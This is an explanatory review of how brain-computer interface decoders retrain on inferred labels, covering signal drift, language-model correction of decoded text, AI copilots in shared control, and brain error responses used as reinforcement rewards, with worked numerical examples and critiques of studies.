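There is evidence that the patterns themselves can last. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, aligned recordings from two people who imagined reaching for targets over 1,106 and 871 days. But one of their techniques, canonical correlation analysis, requires trials matched by movement across days, which researchers can get from a calibration task but not from home use.

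### Two simulated months, one real month and five years of recordings

Wilson and colleagues compared these approaches on 73 sessions recorded over five years from T5, a man paralysed by a spinal cord injury. His signals drifted so quickly that a decoder one to two weeks old typically added a steady pull on the cursor 79% as strong as his strongest effort.

For the offline comparison, the researchers trained a decoder on one session, applied each method once to a later session, and compared the result with retraining on known targets. They focused on 239 pairs of sessions in which correcting the average activity still gave usable results. That correction alone reached 78% of the performance achieved by retraining on known targets. The hidden Markov model, the stabiliser and a neural-network alignment method each reached about 90%, and averaging the outputs of the first two reached 96%. When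 the signals had changed a lot between sessions, every method failed.

This suggested retraining in many small steps, but the gaps in the recordings were too long to test it. Wilson and colleagues therefore simulated a user over 60 days, with signals that matched T5's in strength and average drift. Each movement could last at most 10 seconds.

| Method | Time per target on day 60, after one update from day 0 | Time per target on day 60, after daily updates |
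|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Inference from the selected target | 8.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Stabiliser | 8.6 s | About twice as long as with known targets |
| Known targets | – | 1.5 s |

A decoder that never retrained took 9.6 seconds. With daily updates, the two methods that infer targets did about as well as retraining on known targets. The stabiliser left the cursor uncontrollable in some sessions.

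The chained stabiliser accumulates error because it links today to the reference day through a series of daily rotations. If each estimate has an independent error of 5°, the combined error after 60 days is typically about 39°, and nothing in the procedure removes it. Wilson and colleagues tested this by starting each method from a badly misaligned decoder. However much data the stabiliser had, it could at best avoid adding new errors. Target inference removed most of the old ones because the simulated user was still steering towards real places on the screen.

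The simulation favoured target inference in one respect. Each day it added a steady amount of new activity unrelated to the old, on the assumption that signals from future implants with many electrodes will drift smoothly. This kind of drift weakens and blurs the cursor's response but doesn't turn it consistently to one side. The 30° failure happens only with a consistent turn, so the simulation hardly tested the case in which target inference is most vulnerable.

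T5 then used the methods over 28 days, moving a cursor to random targets whose positions the retraining software did not use. The hidden Markov model did better than both the stabiliser and a fixed decoder with corrected averages. On day 12 the stabiliser was no better than the fixed decoder. By day 28 T5's signals had partly returned to their original state, and the fixed decoder's time per target had fallen from 6.8 seconds on day 14 to 3.6 seconds. In a test on day 28 without visual feedback, the stabiliser and the hidden Markov model performed about equally well. These results from one person over one month support target inference, but errors in chained alignment have been shown to accumulate only in simulation.

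The test closest to home use involved a second man, T11, who used his implant to send emails, browse the web and read e-books. Wilson and colleagues trained decoders on three of these sessions and tested them on recordings with known targets. With less than about 20 minutes of training data, the hidden Markov model generally did better than inference from clicks. More data narrowed the gap with decoders trained on known targets but did not close it. T11 never steered with the new decoders, so the test did not measure the effect his corrections would have had.

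According to Wilson and colleagues, those corrections explain why target inference recovered from large errors in the simulation but failed offline when the signals had changed a lot. Offline, the old decoder's output was computed from recorded signals, so no user was reacting to it.

### Using corrected sentences as labels

Written language has far more structure than a screen of icons, so software can correct text without seeing what the user does next. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, used this structure to correct the output of a decoder for T5, who imagined writing sentences by hand while his implant recorded his brain activity. A neural network turned the signals into probabilities for each letter. A small language model with a vocabulary of 130,000 words assembled these into candidate sentences, and a larger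 one, GPT2-XL, chose among them. The software then treated the chosen sentence as the label and retrained the network to produce it from the same signals.

The software retrained the network after every sentence, which took about 9 seconds, compared with 36 seconds to write the sentence. A single sentence is very little data, so the software mixed it with earlier recordings and added artificial noise. It stopped each update once the network fitted the labels well enough, because with longer training the network began to learn the labels' mistakes.

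T5 did this about once a month for 403 days. With retraining, an average of 6.2% of words were wrong, compared with 26.5% for the original decoder. In a reanalysis of the first 228 days, the error was 3.7% with the language model's labels and 2.1% with the true sentences. It was 23.0% with the stabiliser and 23.2% with no retraining. That agrees with Wilson and colleagues' findings, but both studies tested T5 and share several researchers, so they are not independent evidence against alignment.

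Most of the benefit came from the language model. When Fan and colleagues used the network's raw output as the label, 19.2% of letters were wrong, compared with 4.8% when they used corrected text. Without outside knowledge, the network mostly learned to repeat its own errors. The language model supplies that knowledge, as the user's steering does for a cursor, but its corrections are based on what people usually write rather than on what this person meant. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that such knowledge can come to dominate the neural evidence. T5 was copying sentences from a collection of published English, which is the easiest case for a language model.

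### A language model that learns from its own text

Researchers can rerun a language model from the same starting point with different data, which they can't do with a person. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, October 2026) takes advantage of this to investigate what causes the damage when a model trains on its own output. The study used models whose weights keep changing during use. Each model read the beginning of a book, continued it for about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and took a training step on every 1,024 tokens it produced. The researchers occasionally measured how well it predicted real passages from later in the book. A control model also wrote and read its own text but discarded the updates.

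Keeping the updates made prediction worse in all three model sizes. In the smallest model, the loss rose by 3.01 nats more than in the control, so the model gave the correct next token, on average, about a twentieth of the probability that the control gave it. The difference was 6.00 nats in the middle model and 0.40 in the largest. The same kind of update improved prediction when the text was real.

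The harm came mainly from each update changing the text used for the next one, rather than from machine-written text being poor training data. Luo and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model write all the text while a separate model learned from it. The learner still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, but over 98% of the harm disappeared in the two smaller models.

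Bad text can also worsen a language model's predictions without changing its weights, because each prediction depends on the recent text. Luo and colleagues recorded a stream that had already degenerated and gave it to a model that hadn't written it. The model's loss rose by 1.61 nats when it read the stream without learning and by 3.87 nats when it also learned from it, so the changes to its weights added a further 2.27 nats.

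The researchers also compared copies of a model that were identical except for a single update. When the model had been learning from its own text, keeping the update improved its fit to the text it had just written by 0.035 nats but worsened its prediction of the next real passage by 0.038 nats. A system evaluated by its fit to its own output would therefore have appeared to improve. The harm was also uneven, which the averages did not show. Late in the streams, only 12 of 72 comparisons showed a large worsening, and all 12 came from 4 of the 24 recorded texts.

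When real text replaced 33 of the 105 chunks at even intervals, about 6% of the harm remained, compared with about 60% when the same 33 chunks were grouped into bursts. The harm also almost vanished when the software kept only updates that didn't worsen prediction of a separate real passage, though in the smallest model this meant rejecting 914 of 936 updates.

Much of this doesn't apply to neural signals. The language model wrote both the question and the answer, whereas an implant keeps recording a person who has a goal, so even a decoder with bad labels constantly receives new evidence. The person also objects when things go wrong. A simple cursor decoder has no long memory of its past output, so reading that output can't harm it, although its mistakes do change what the user does next. Discarding every update is safe for a language model because English stays the same while the model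 generates text. It is less safe for an implant, since a decoder that never changed got a quarter of T5's words wrong. The sizes of the effects in language models can't be used to predict those in implants. In both cases, though, a better fit to self-made labels is no evidence of improvement, and outside evidence works best when it comes often.

### When wrong guesses cancel out and when they build up

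Self-labelling corrects a decoder when the user can still reach enough targets and the wrong labels are inconsistent with one another. Jarosiewicz and colleagues simulated 80 neurons and shifted the preferred directions of some of them at random. With a quarter or half of the neurons shifted, retraining on labels inferred from the selected targets repaired the decoder in all 20 runs, within one or two three-minute blocks. With three quarters shifted, it succeeded in 17 runs. With every neuron shifted, it succeeded in only two, where the shifts happened to offset one another enough for the cursor to reach four targets. Those four provided the first good labels, the improved decoder reached more targets, and control was perfect within four blocks. The simulated user always aimed straight at the target, so a person who could compensate for a poor decoder might do better.

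Label errors are more dangerous when they are consistent than when they are random. Fan and colleagues changed letters in the labels at random and found that the retrained decoder's error rate, after correction by the language model, rose much more slowly than the error rate of the labels. But a language model's mistakes aren't random. Suppose a user often writes to a friend called Maren, and the language model's vocabulary includes "Karen" but not "Maren". The label will be wrong however clearly the user writes the name, and each message will train the decoder to read that M as a K. Other words beginning with M would counteract this, so the damage might be limited to the name, but the name would still get harder to write with every attempt.

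Users can also confirm a mistake by putting up with it. Someone who gives up on a distant icon and clicks a nearer one provides a wrong label that looks as reliable as any other. Even a successful correction can preserve the original error. If the cursor pulls to the left, the user pushes right to keep it still. Software that keeps re-estimating average neural activity during use will gradually treat this push as the resting state, so the pull returns and the user has to keep pushing indefinitely. Jarosiewicz and colleagues avoided this by freezing the averages while the user was typing and estimating the pull from the fastest third of cursor movements. A steady pull speeds up movements in its direction and slows those against it, so the fastest movements reveal the pull and exclude most of the user's efforts to resist it.

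## When predictive text or an AI assistant supplies part of the intention

In Fan and colleagues' handwriting study, the language model that produced the training labels also determined what participant T5 saw on the screen. Many brain-to-text systems work this way, so part of each message comes from statistics about how other people write.

The P300 speller is the simplest example of this. The user wears an EEG cap and looks at one letter in a grid while the rows and columns flash in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the chosen letter flashes, the brain produces a response called the P300, and the software looks for the row and column that triggered it. EEG is so noisy that one round of flashes is rarely enough to identify the letter. Speier, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing with Dynamic Classification Improves P300 Speller Accuracy*, added language statistics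 to the evidence from the flashes.

In *Improving P300 Spelling Rate using Language Models and Predictive Spelling*, Speier, Arnold and colleagues describe two ways a language model can help a speller. It can suggest whole words for the user to select, or it can work inside the classifier, the part of the software that identifies each letter. Users can see and refuse a suggested word, but they can't see the language model's effect inside the classifier.

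### Combining the signal with the context

The classifier uses Bayes' rule:

P(letter | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | letter) × P(letter | context)

The first factor on the right is how well the signal fits a letter. The second, called the prior, is the probability the language model assigns to that letter given the text so far. The software multiplies the two for every letter and scales the results so they add up to 1. The rule assumes that the signal depends only on the letter the user wants.

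Suppose someone is writing to a friend called Thyra and has typed "Th", and the only candidates for the next letter are *e* and *y*. The signal favours *y* by 3 to 1, and the context favours *e* by 20 to 1. Combining them gives odds of 20 to 3 for *e*, a probability of about 0.87, so *e* is selected.

If both numbers are accurate, *e* is the best guess, since people in this position want it 87 times out of 100. But the other 13 cases are concentrated in unusual names, slang and other text that the language model rates as unlikely.

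Further flashes can reverse the result. If each round independently favours *y* by 3 to 1, three rounds together favour it by 27 to 1, which outweighs the context. But many spellers save time by stopping once one letter is probable enough. With a threshold of 0.9, adding the language model increases the rounds needed to type *y* from two to five and reduces those needed for *e* from two to one. Because *e* is 20 times as common here, the average falls from 2 rounds to about 1.2, so the language model makes typing much faster overall but Thyra's name slower to type. With a threshold of 0.85, the software types *e* after the first round, stopping before it collects the evidence that would have corrected the error.

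The wrong letter then becomes part of the context for predicting the next one. After "The", the language model gives a space or an *n* a high probability, so the *r* in "Thyra" also becomes harder to type. In *A Multi-Context Character Prediction Model for a Brain-Computer Interface*, Dudy, Bedrick and colleagues (2018) proposed keeping several possible versions of the earlier text instead of treating each selected letter as certain. In a poster on the same work, Dudy and colleagues noted that errors spread quickly when the software treats every past selection as correct.

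The choice also depends on whether the decoder's confidence is accurate. If the signal favoured *y* by 30 to 1 but the decoder reported 3 to 1, the software would choose *e* even though *y* was the better answer. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that current brain-to-text systems express some confidence, but it doesn't reliably separate their correct predictions from their wrong ones. Engineers can reduce the language model's influence by raising the prior to a power below 1. In the Thyra example, any power below about 0.37 would make the software choose *y* after one round, but it would also cause more errors in ordinary words.

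### When the output becomes a label

If the software stores the *e* as a label and retrains on it, the decoder learns the wrong meaning for the signal. Suppose that in places like this one, the user wants *e* 2,000 times and *y* 100 times. One unclear pattern of brain activity accompanies 10% of the attempts at *e* and 30% of the attempts at *y*, so it is three times as likely when the user wants *y*. It occurs 200 times with *e* and 30 times with *y*, and the software labels all 230 as *e*. Even if the software labels every clearer signal correctly, the training data contain no example of the unclear pattern labelled *y*. As with Maren's name, correctly labelled letters in other words would partly correct the error.

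Storing the probabilities instead of the winning letter avoids the problem in this case. Each unclear signal then counts as 0.87 of an *e* and 0.13 of a *y*, which adds up to the correct 200 and 30. But this works only if the language model's probabilities are right for the user. If Thyra's father wanted *y* in half of these places, retraining on the same probabilities would teach the decoder that the pattern favours *e* by about 4 to 1.

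These numbers describe an unfavourable case. T5's copied sentences were an easy one, and retraining on corrected text improved his decoder.

### How much the language model contributes

An August 2026 preprint by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues measured how much the language model contributes to P300 spelling. Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarises it. The researchers re-decoded 3,373 recorded selections by 47 people with ALS, using 25 language models. The simplest were 5-grams, which predict each item from the four before it, and the largest had 46.7 billion parameters.

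Their measure is the language model's share of the "posterior displacement". The posterior is the set of final probabilities from Bayes' rule, and the displacement is how far the evidence has moved them. Yesil Science doesn't give the formula, but logarithms of the odds give a rough idea of such a share. In the Thyra example, the context contributes log 20 and the signal contributes log 3 in the opposite direction, so the language model supplies about 73% of their combined magnitude.

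In the recordings, the language model's share averaged 8.6%, with a median of 2.9%, so a minority of cases with much larger shares must have pulled up the average. The results were similar across 21 neural language models. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose a correct letter that the neural evidence alone would have missed.

This is reassuring about letter-by-letter spelling, where the user's signals evidently determine most of the output. But the 4.4% includes only letters that the language model corrected. The summary has no figure for how often the model replaced a correct letter with a wrong one, which we would need to judge its net effect. The share of corrected letters would presumably be larger in a speller that stops flashing sooner, because it would collect less neural evidence to weigh against the language model.

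A retrospective study also can't show how users adapt, since the people in the recordings never saw the new outputs. Someone who finds that "Thyra" keeps turning into "There" may start writing "my friend" instead. The language model would then make fewer errors, partly because the user had stopped trying to write the name.

### Selecting whole phrases

When a system suggests phrases, the user supplies much less of the text. Engineers at Rutgers University developed ChatBCI-Assist, a P300 speller with a language model that proposes words and phrases to fit the conversation. Spelling "I want water" letter by letter can take more than a dozen selections, according to Shore News Network's *Rutgers Engineers Build AI System That Turns Brain Signals Into Words*. With ChatBCI-Assist, the user might choose "give me water" with one selection.

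The engineers tested it on ten healthy people. Chip.pl's *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI* (2026) reports 19.7 characters per minute when participants had to copy sentences exactly, and 30.7 when they only had to preserve the meaning. This was nearly two and three times as fast as with ordinary dictionary suggestions, and participants found the system less tiring. Trials with people who have ALS are still being planned.

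Chip.pl rightly warns against reading this as a threefold improvement in decoding the brain. If a screen offers 36 options, one selection conveys at most about 5.2 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. That limit is the same for a single letter and a twenty-letter phrase, so choosing the phrase adds more characters to the speed figure but no more information from the user.

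Users can refuse every suggestion and spell the words themselves, but this is much slower. At five seconds per selection, "I want water" takes a minute to spell, while accepting a suggestion takes five seconds. A user may therefore accept wording they would never have chosen. The selection shows that the phrase was good enough given the time it saved, which is weaker evidence than a label in a training set normally implies.

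### Shared control of a cursor and a robotic arm

Assistants can also supply part of a movement. In shared control, software infers the user's goal and helps them reach it, while the user keeps some control. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues built two such assistants for people steering with EEG.

The cursor assistant used information about the task and the history of the movement to work out where the user wanted to go. It was a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs, and it learned by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. The system combined its control with the decoder's output. A simple way to do that is a weighted average:

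cursor velocity = (1 − β) × decoded velocity + β × assistant's velocity

where β (beta) is the assistant's share, between 0 and 1.

With the robotic-arm assistant, the user steered the arm horizontally over a table while a camera and a vision model located the four blocks and four crosses on it. The arm came down as it approached a block or cross, and within 2.54 cm of one it automatically picked up or put down a block. The assistant used the arm's closeness to a block or cross as evidence of what the user wanted.

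One participant, S2, was paralysed by a spinal cord injury and controlled the system by attempting leg movements. The other three had no paralysis. In the cursor task, they had to reach one of eight targets within 24 seconds and stay on it for half a second. S2's hit rate was 3.9 times higher with the assistant, according to the abstract that Special Education Today reproduces. The supplement to the paper gives the results for moving a single block with the arm:

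| Participant | Successes without the assistant | Successes with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

S2 could do nothing useful with the arm without assistance, which raises the question of how much S2 contributed to the assisted result. Four blocks and four crosses allow 16 possible moves. If the prompts were spread evenly over these moves, an assistant that ignored the user would succeed in about 6% of trials, or 2 of 32. S2 succeeded in 10 of the 32, so S2's signals must have guided the arm, although most trials still failed.

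The gains apply to people whose EEG already carried a usable signal. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with spinal cord injuries but stopped after a day because the participants' EEG didn't change enough when they attempted leg movements.

The assistant's rules could also cause errors. In four of S2's seven trials of a longer task, moving all four blocks in a set order, the arm acted only if it was also moving toward the block or cross it had reached. Twice it failed to put a block down on a cross that S2 had reached, which delayed S2 by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it passed over the correct block and then picked up a wrong one. A log of completed actions would record that wrong block as S2's choice.

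### What assistance does to later data

The gains in speed and success were measured with the assistant switched on. The effect of assistance on a decoder later trained on the same sessions mostly has to be inferred, but the cursor equations suggest what to expect.

An assistant can hide a decoder's errors. Suppose signal drift has rotated the decoder's output by 30°, and an assistant with β = 0.8 has correctly inferred the target. If the decoder and the assistant output the same speed, the cursor starts only about 6° off course. Performance looks good, so neither the user nor the engineers have much reason to recalibrate until the assistant infers the wrong target or someone switches it off.

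The user also has less reason to make an effort. At β = 0.8, someone who produces half the usual signal loses only 10% of the cursor's speed, which helps people who tire easily. But if the software then refits the decoder using the cursor's speed as the label, it pairs half the signal with 90% of the speed, so the decoder's weights grow by 80%. The noise in its output grows by the same amount, which the user will notice if the assistant is switched off.

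When the assistant guesses wrong, the system may record that guess as the user's intention. Suppose the user aims at a target at 0° and the assistant steers toward its neighbour at 45°. The cursor sets off at 22.5° if they share control equally, and at about 36° if the assistant's share is 0.8 (β = 0.8). The user can push back, but now has to overcome the assistant's steering as well as the decoder's errors. If the user gives in, the assistant's guess becomes the label.

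Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by training their decoder's neural network on separate tasks. In one of them, a prompt such as "Left Leg" appeared at a random place on the screen. The label came from the prompt, so no assistant could influence it. The prompt's position was unrelated to the action, so the network couldn't succeed by picking up eye movements. The targets also stayed on the screen for a fixed time, however well the user did. If a successful selection had ended the trial, the actions that the decoder already recognised well would have contributed less data than the others. These separate tasks require calibration time that retraining during ordinary use was supposed to save.

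### Speed, independence and authorship

Someone who can't speak would lose more than they gained by refusing this help. T15's system, like other fast speech decoders, turns neural signals into probabilities for speech sounds and then uses a language model to find the words. With it, he averaged 56 words per minute at home, compared with about 6.3 when he typed with head movements, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*. He used it without researchers present to talk with his family and do his job. Errors that would be unacceptable in a medical record may matter little in a conversation, where he can see the text and correct a misunderstanding.

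Users don't always want the most help available. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred to have more control themselves, even though a highly autonomous system could outperform direct control by brain signals. A higher success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant is doing what its user wants.

The same applies to text. Khajehnejad and colleagues count authorship and the origin of decoded words among the ethical problems of speech interfaces. They note that decoding low-level features such as speech sounds leaves a system more exposed to noise and signal drift, while decoding meaning gives the language model more influence over the text.

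Someone who selects "give me water" has made the request even though software composed the wording, and a request for water probably needs no more authorship than that. A marriage vow, a will or an answer to a doctor's question about consent needs more, because a small change in wording can alter what the person has agreed to. ICT&health's *BCI geeft ALS-patiënt zijn stem terug* reports that T15 rated 92% of his sentences as correct or mostly correct. Since 53.3% were fully correct at the first attempt, the text of roughly four sentences out of ten was close to what he meant but not the same. A listener hearing one of these sentences read aloud can't tell which words were his.

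## Using the brain's error response as a training reward

A click or an accepted phrase is weak evidence that a system did what its user wanted, because a user who tolerates a mistake leaves the same record. Error-related potentials, which are brief brain responses that follow the perception of an error and can be measured at the scalp, may provide better evidence. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* describes such signals as implicit input because they arise naturally during the interaction and require no extra effort from the user.

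### From a brain response to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries actions and gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, to earn more reward. Normally a programmer decides what earns a reward. In this method, part of the reward comes from a person who watches the agent while wearing an EEG cap. The agent acts, for example by moving a robot arm towards a can. A classifier then uses the next second or two of EEG to estimate p, the probability that the person saw an error. The software converts p into a reward and updates the policy, which the agent uses to choose the next action the person sees.

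One way to combine this with an ordinary task reward is

total reward = task reward + w(0.5 − p)

where w sets how much the brain response counts. With w = 0.3, an action that looks wrong to the classifier (p = 0.9) costs the agent 0.12, and one that looks fine (p = 0.2) earns it 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. When the classifier has no idea (p = 0.5), the neural term is zero. The task reward might be a bonus for delivering the can and a penalty for hitting something. Such events are rare early in training, so an agent with only the task reward may go a long time without learning anything useful, whereas the neural term gives it some feedback after every action.

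The error response can also serve as a brake. Expansión's *La IA llega a un nuevo nivel* (2026) describes an Oklahoma State University project in which the response makes a robot slow down, stop or give more control back to the person. The response appears before the person can physically correct the robot, so the robot can react sooner. The project adds formal safety constraints so that a misread brain signal can't trigger something more dangerous than the original error. A false alarm then briefly delays the robot, but if the signal is also used for training, it teaches the agent something wrong as well.

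### What a mediocre detector can teach

*Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* reports that detecting a mental state from a single stretch of EEG typically works 65 to 95% of the time. If a detector catches 75% of errors and raises a false alarm on 25% of correct actions, the chance that an alarm marks a real error depends on how often the agent is wrong.

| Per 1,000 actions | Half of actions wrong | 5% of actions wrong |
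|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 375 | 37.5 |
| False alarms | 125 | 237.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 75% | 14% |
| Wrong labels before correction | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong labels if the software reverses every flagged choice | 250 | 250 |

The last two rows describe a decoder that chooses between left and right and retrains on its own choices. If the detector raises an alarm after "left", the software changes the label to "right". Relabelling single actions this way does the most harm to the most accurate decoders. It halves the number of wrong labels when the decoder is guessing, but multiplies it by five when the decoder is already 95% accurate.

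Discarding flagged actions is safer. If 5% of 1,000 actions are wrong, it leaves 725 labels, of which 12.5 (1.7%) are wrong. But it also discards a quarter of the correct actions, and if false alarms are more common after unusual movements, the decoder will be trained on too few examples of those movements.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate this detector because it doesn't need to know which individual alarms are right. Count an alarm as p = 1 and silence as p = 0, and leave out w. Correct actions then earn 0.25 on average and wrong ones −0.25. If h is the share of errors that the detector catches, f is the share of correct actions that set it off, and e is the share of actions that are wrong, the average reward is

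0.5 − f − (h − f)e

With h = 0.75 and f = 0.25, a policy that is wrong half the time gets an average reward of 0, and one that is wrong 5% of the time gets 0.225. Fewer errors mean a higher average reward, even when most alarms are false, as long as h is larger than f and both are the same for every policy.

Errors in detecting the brain's response make it slower to compare policies. Telling a policy with 5% errors from one with 10%, by a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,600 actions from each, compared with about 220 with a perfect detector.

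*Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders* (Gürel and Mehring, 2012) proposed a method that uses averages in this way to retrain a cursor decoder. A simulated user chose targets that the decoder didn't know. The software tried random decoder settings in randomly chosen episodes and built a model of which settings led to a low cost, without receiving a corrected label for any single moment. The cost could be the number of error signals, each marking a moment when the cursor strayed too far from the intended movement.

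They also proposed a penalty that doesn't require an error response. It increases with the strength of the user's control signals, because a user struggling with a bad decoder tends to send stronger and more variable ones. Their simulated user always kept trying, but a real user who gave up would also send weak signals, which the software would treat as success.

### Robot arms trained on recordings

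Two 2025 papers from Korea University applied the neural reward to a simulated robot arm. In the first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025), the arm had to pick up a can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. During training, the software replayed recorded EEG rather than using signals from people watching the arm. The recordings came from a public dataset in which twelve people had watched a real robot do things they didn't expect.

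Live training would have taken far too long. Each run had 150,000 steps, and the classifier worked on two-second windows of EEG. Supplying a separate window for every step would have taken a person 83 hours per run, and the experiment had five runs for each of the twelve people.

In the last third of training, the arm completed the task in 39% of attempts with the neural reward, compared with 54% with a detailed reward the researchers wrote by hand and 0% with only a reward for success and penalties for collisions. The neural reward here was 1 − p instead of 0.5 − p, so it was never negative. This would encourage an agent to delay success if success ended the episode early, but every episode ran for 1,000 steps.

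Kim and colleagues suggest that the arm's longer paths reflect people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles. This is hard to accept, because the people in the recordings never saw those obstacles and nobody rated the arm's paths. The researchers measured the paths against a route they had defined themselves.

The November paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the formula with 0.5 − p and varied the weight. It used the same recordings and trained twelve classifiers, one for each person, each on the other eleven people's data. The robot was again simulated, and training ran for 250,000 steps.

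| Weight of the neural term (w) | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 on the neural reward worked best. At 0.5, the arm became too cautious and succeeded less often than with no neural reward. Kim and colleagues then used the 0.3 weight with all twelve classifiers, repeating each run with five random seeds (different random starting conditions), and report faster learning for nearly every person.

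The gain at 0.3 is less certain than it looks. Success rates had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points between runs. The difference between 22% and 37% is therefore about two standard errors if each average covers 60 runs, but only about half a standard error if each covers five. The researchers also chose 0.3 because it did best out of five weights, which tends to exaggerate a result. The paper doesn't give the size of the bonus for success, so it is unclear what a weight of 0.3 would mean for another robot.

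A more basic problem is how a recording of someone watching one robot can be used to evaluate another robot's movements. The November paper describes feeding the recordings to the classifier in sequence, but it doesn't explain how the software matched them to the simulated arm's movements. If the order was unrelated to those movements, the neural reward carried no information about them, and any benefit came from something else, such as the extra randomness. If the software picked an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the reward came from a rule the researchers wrote, and the EEG only added realistic noise to it. That would still be a useful test of how much noise the learning can tolerate.

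Shuffling the EEG recordings would show whether it mattered that each one was paired with the right moment. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes such a check for a system that adds EEG to a robot's other sensors. The check measures whether the EEG improves each prediction, and then whether correctly paired EEG does better than EEG taken at random from other moments. If a system passes the first test but fails the second, the improvement did not depend on what the person's brain was doing at that moment.

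Neither 2025 paper reports such a comparison. Most classifiers in the July experiment were 70 to 90% accurate, but some were barely better than chance, and the arm often learned well even with the weak ones. The researchers interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the content of the signal hardly mattered. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that better classifiers were generally associated with higher returns, which is some evidence that the content did matter.

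Even if they matched the arm's movements perfectly, recorded brain responses couldn't show how the loop affects the person. They stay the same however the agent behaves, so they can't capture someone getting bored with the arm, learning how it tends to move or starting to trust it.

### Experiments with the person in the loop

In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), Zander and colleagues used people's brain responses to steer a cursor in real time. Participants watched the cursor jump around a grid that contained a target. After each jump, a classifier estimated from the EEG how well the jump had matched the person's expectations, and the software made jumps in the higher-rated directions more likely. The cursor reached the target without anyone giving it a command.

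The brain response grew in proportion to how far a jump departed from what the viewer expected. The viewer knew where the cursor ought to go, so a jump in the wrong direction was both unexpected and unwanted. The experiment shows that the loop can work in real time, but not whether the cursor was learning what viewers wanted or what they expected.

A second live experiment used the error response to retrain a decoder. The decoder ran on a chip made of memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. The chip can therefore store the decoder's weights as resistances and adjust them in place. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Tianjin University and the University of Hong Kong published the work in *Nature Electronics* in February 2025 as *A memristor-based adaptive neuromorphic decoder for brain–computer interfaces* (HKU, 2025).

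Ten people used the interface for six hours on average. Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the system treated error-related potentials as the brain's feedback on the decoder's output and used them to collect new training examples as it ran. Accuracy was about 20% higher than with a conventional interface. (If the conventional one got 60% right, that could mean 72% or 80%.) At first most of the improvement came from updates to the decoder, but the brain's contribution grew until the two were balanced.

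This is the best evidence here that error responses can be part of a helpful learning loop with real people, and six hours is long enough for the user to change. But the study compared the system with a conventional interface, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the error response and how much from retraining of any kind. Comparing it with a decoder retrained on its own guesses would separate the two.

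The finding about the brain's share also needs care, given Waggoner's objection that a change in the decoder can look like a change in the user. The researchers tracked how clearly the task-related EEG stood out from the noise, which is better evidence than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the decoder's weights. A clearer signal suggests that the users were learning, but it doesn't show that the error-driven updates caused the learning, since people may also improve with hours of practice on a fixed decoder.

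### When the agent changes the detection rates

The reassuring result about average reward requires h and f to stay the same while the policy changes, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, list attention, fatigue, motivation and emotion among the things that make EEG vary over time, and watching a robot for an hour affects all of them. The error detector also decodes brain signals, so it is subject to the same signal drift as the decoder it may be correcting.

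Surprise also affects how strongly the brain responds to an outcome. Hoy et al. measured EEG while people performed a timing task and learned how they had done. One response followed losses and another followed wins, and each was larger when the result was more surprising. A later response reflected how probable the outcome had been. The participants were reacting to their own results, so the findings may not carry over exactly to someone watching a robot. If they do, the strength of an error response depends on how often errors have happened before.

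This could slow the agent's learning early in training. If the agent fails nine times out of ten, the watcher comes to expect failure and is surprised by success. A classifier that responds partly to surprise might then flag 50% of errors and 45% of correct actions. The gap between h and f would shrink from 0.5 to 0.05. Because the number of actions needed to tell good actions from bad grows with the inverse square of this gap, the agent would need roughly a hundred times as much data. Later, when errors are rare, each one should be more surprising and easier to detect, if the watcher is still paying attention.

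The brain's error response may be less dependable when someone is watching a machine that is nearly always right. *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias* examines how brain activity follows an AI partner's decisions, and perceived reliability is one factor it considers. Whether the person cares about the outcome may also matter. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, brain activity differed between a human partner's errors and an artificial partner's only when the participant shared a goal with the partner. *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* notes that researchers have typically recorded reward and error signals from people who only observe a robot. Someone who depends on a robotic arm to eat has more at stake than an observer, so a detector trained on observers might have quite different error rates for that person.

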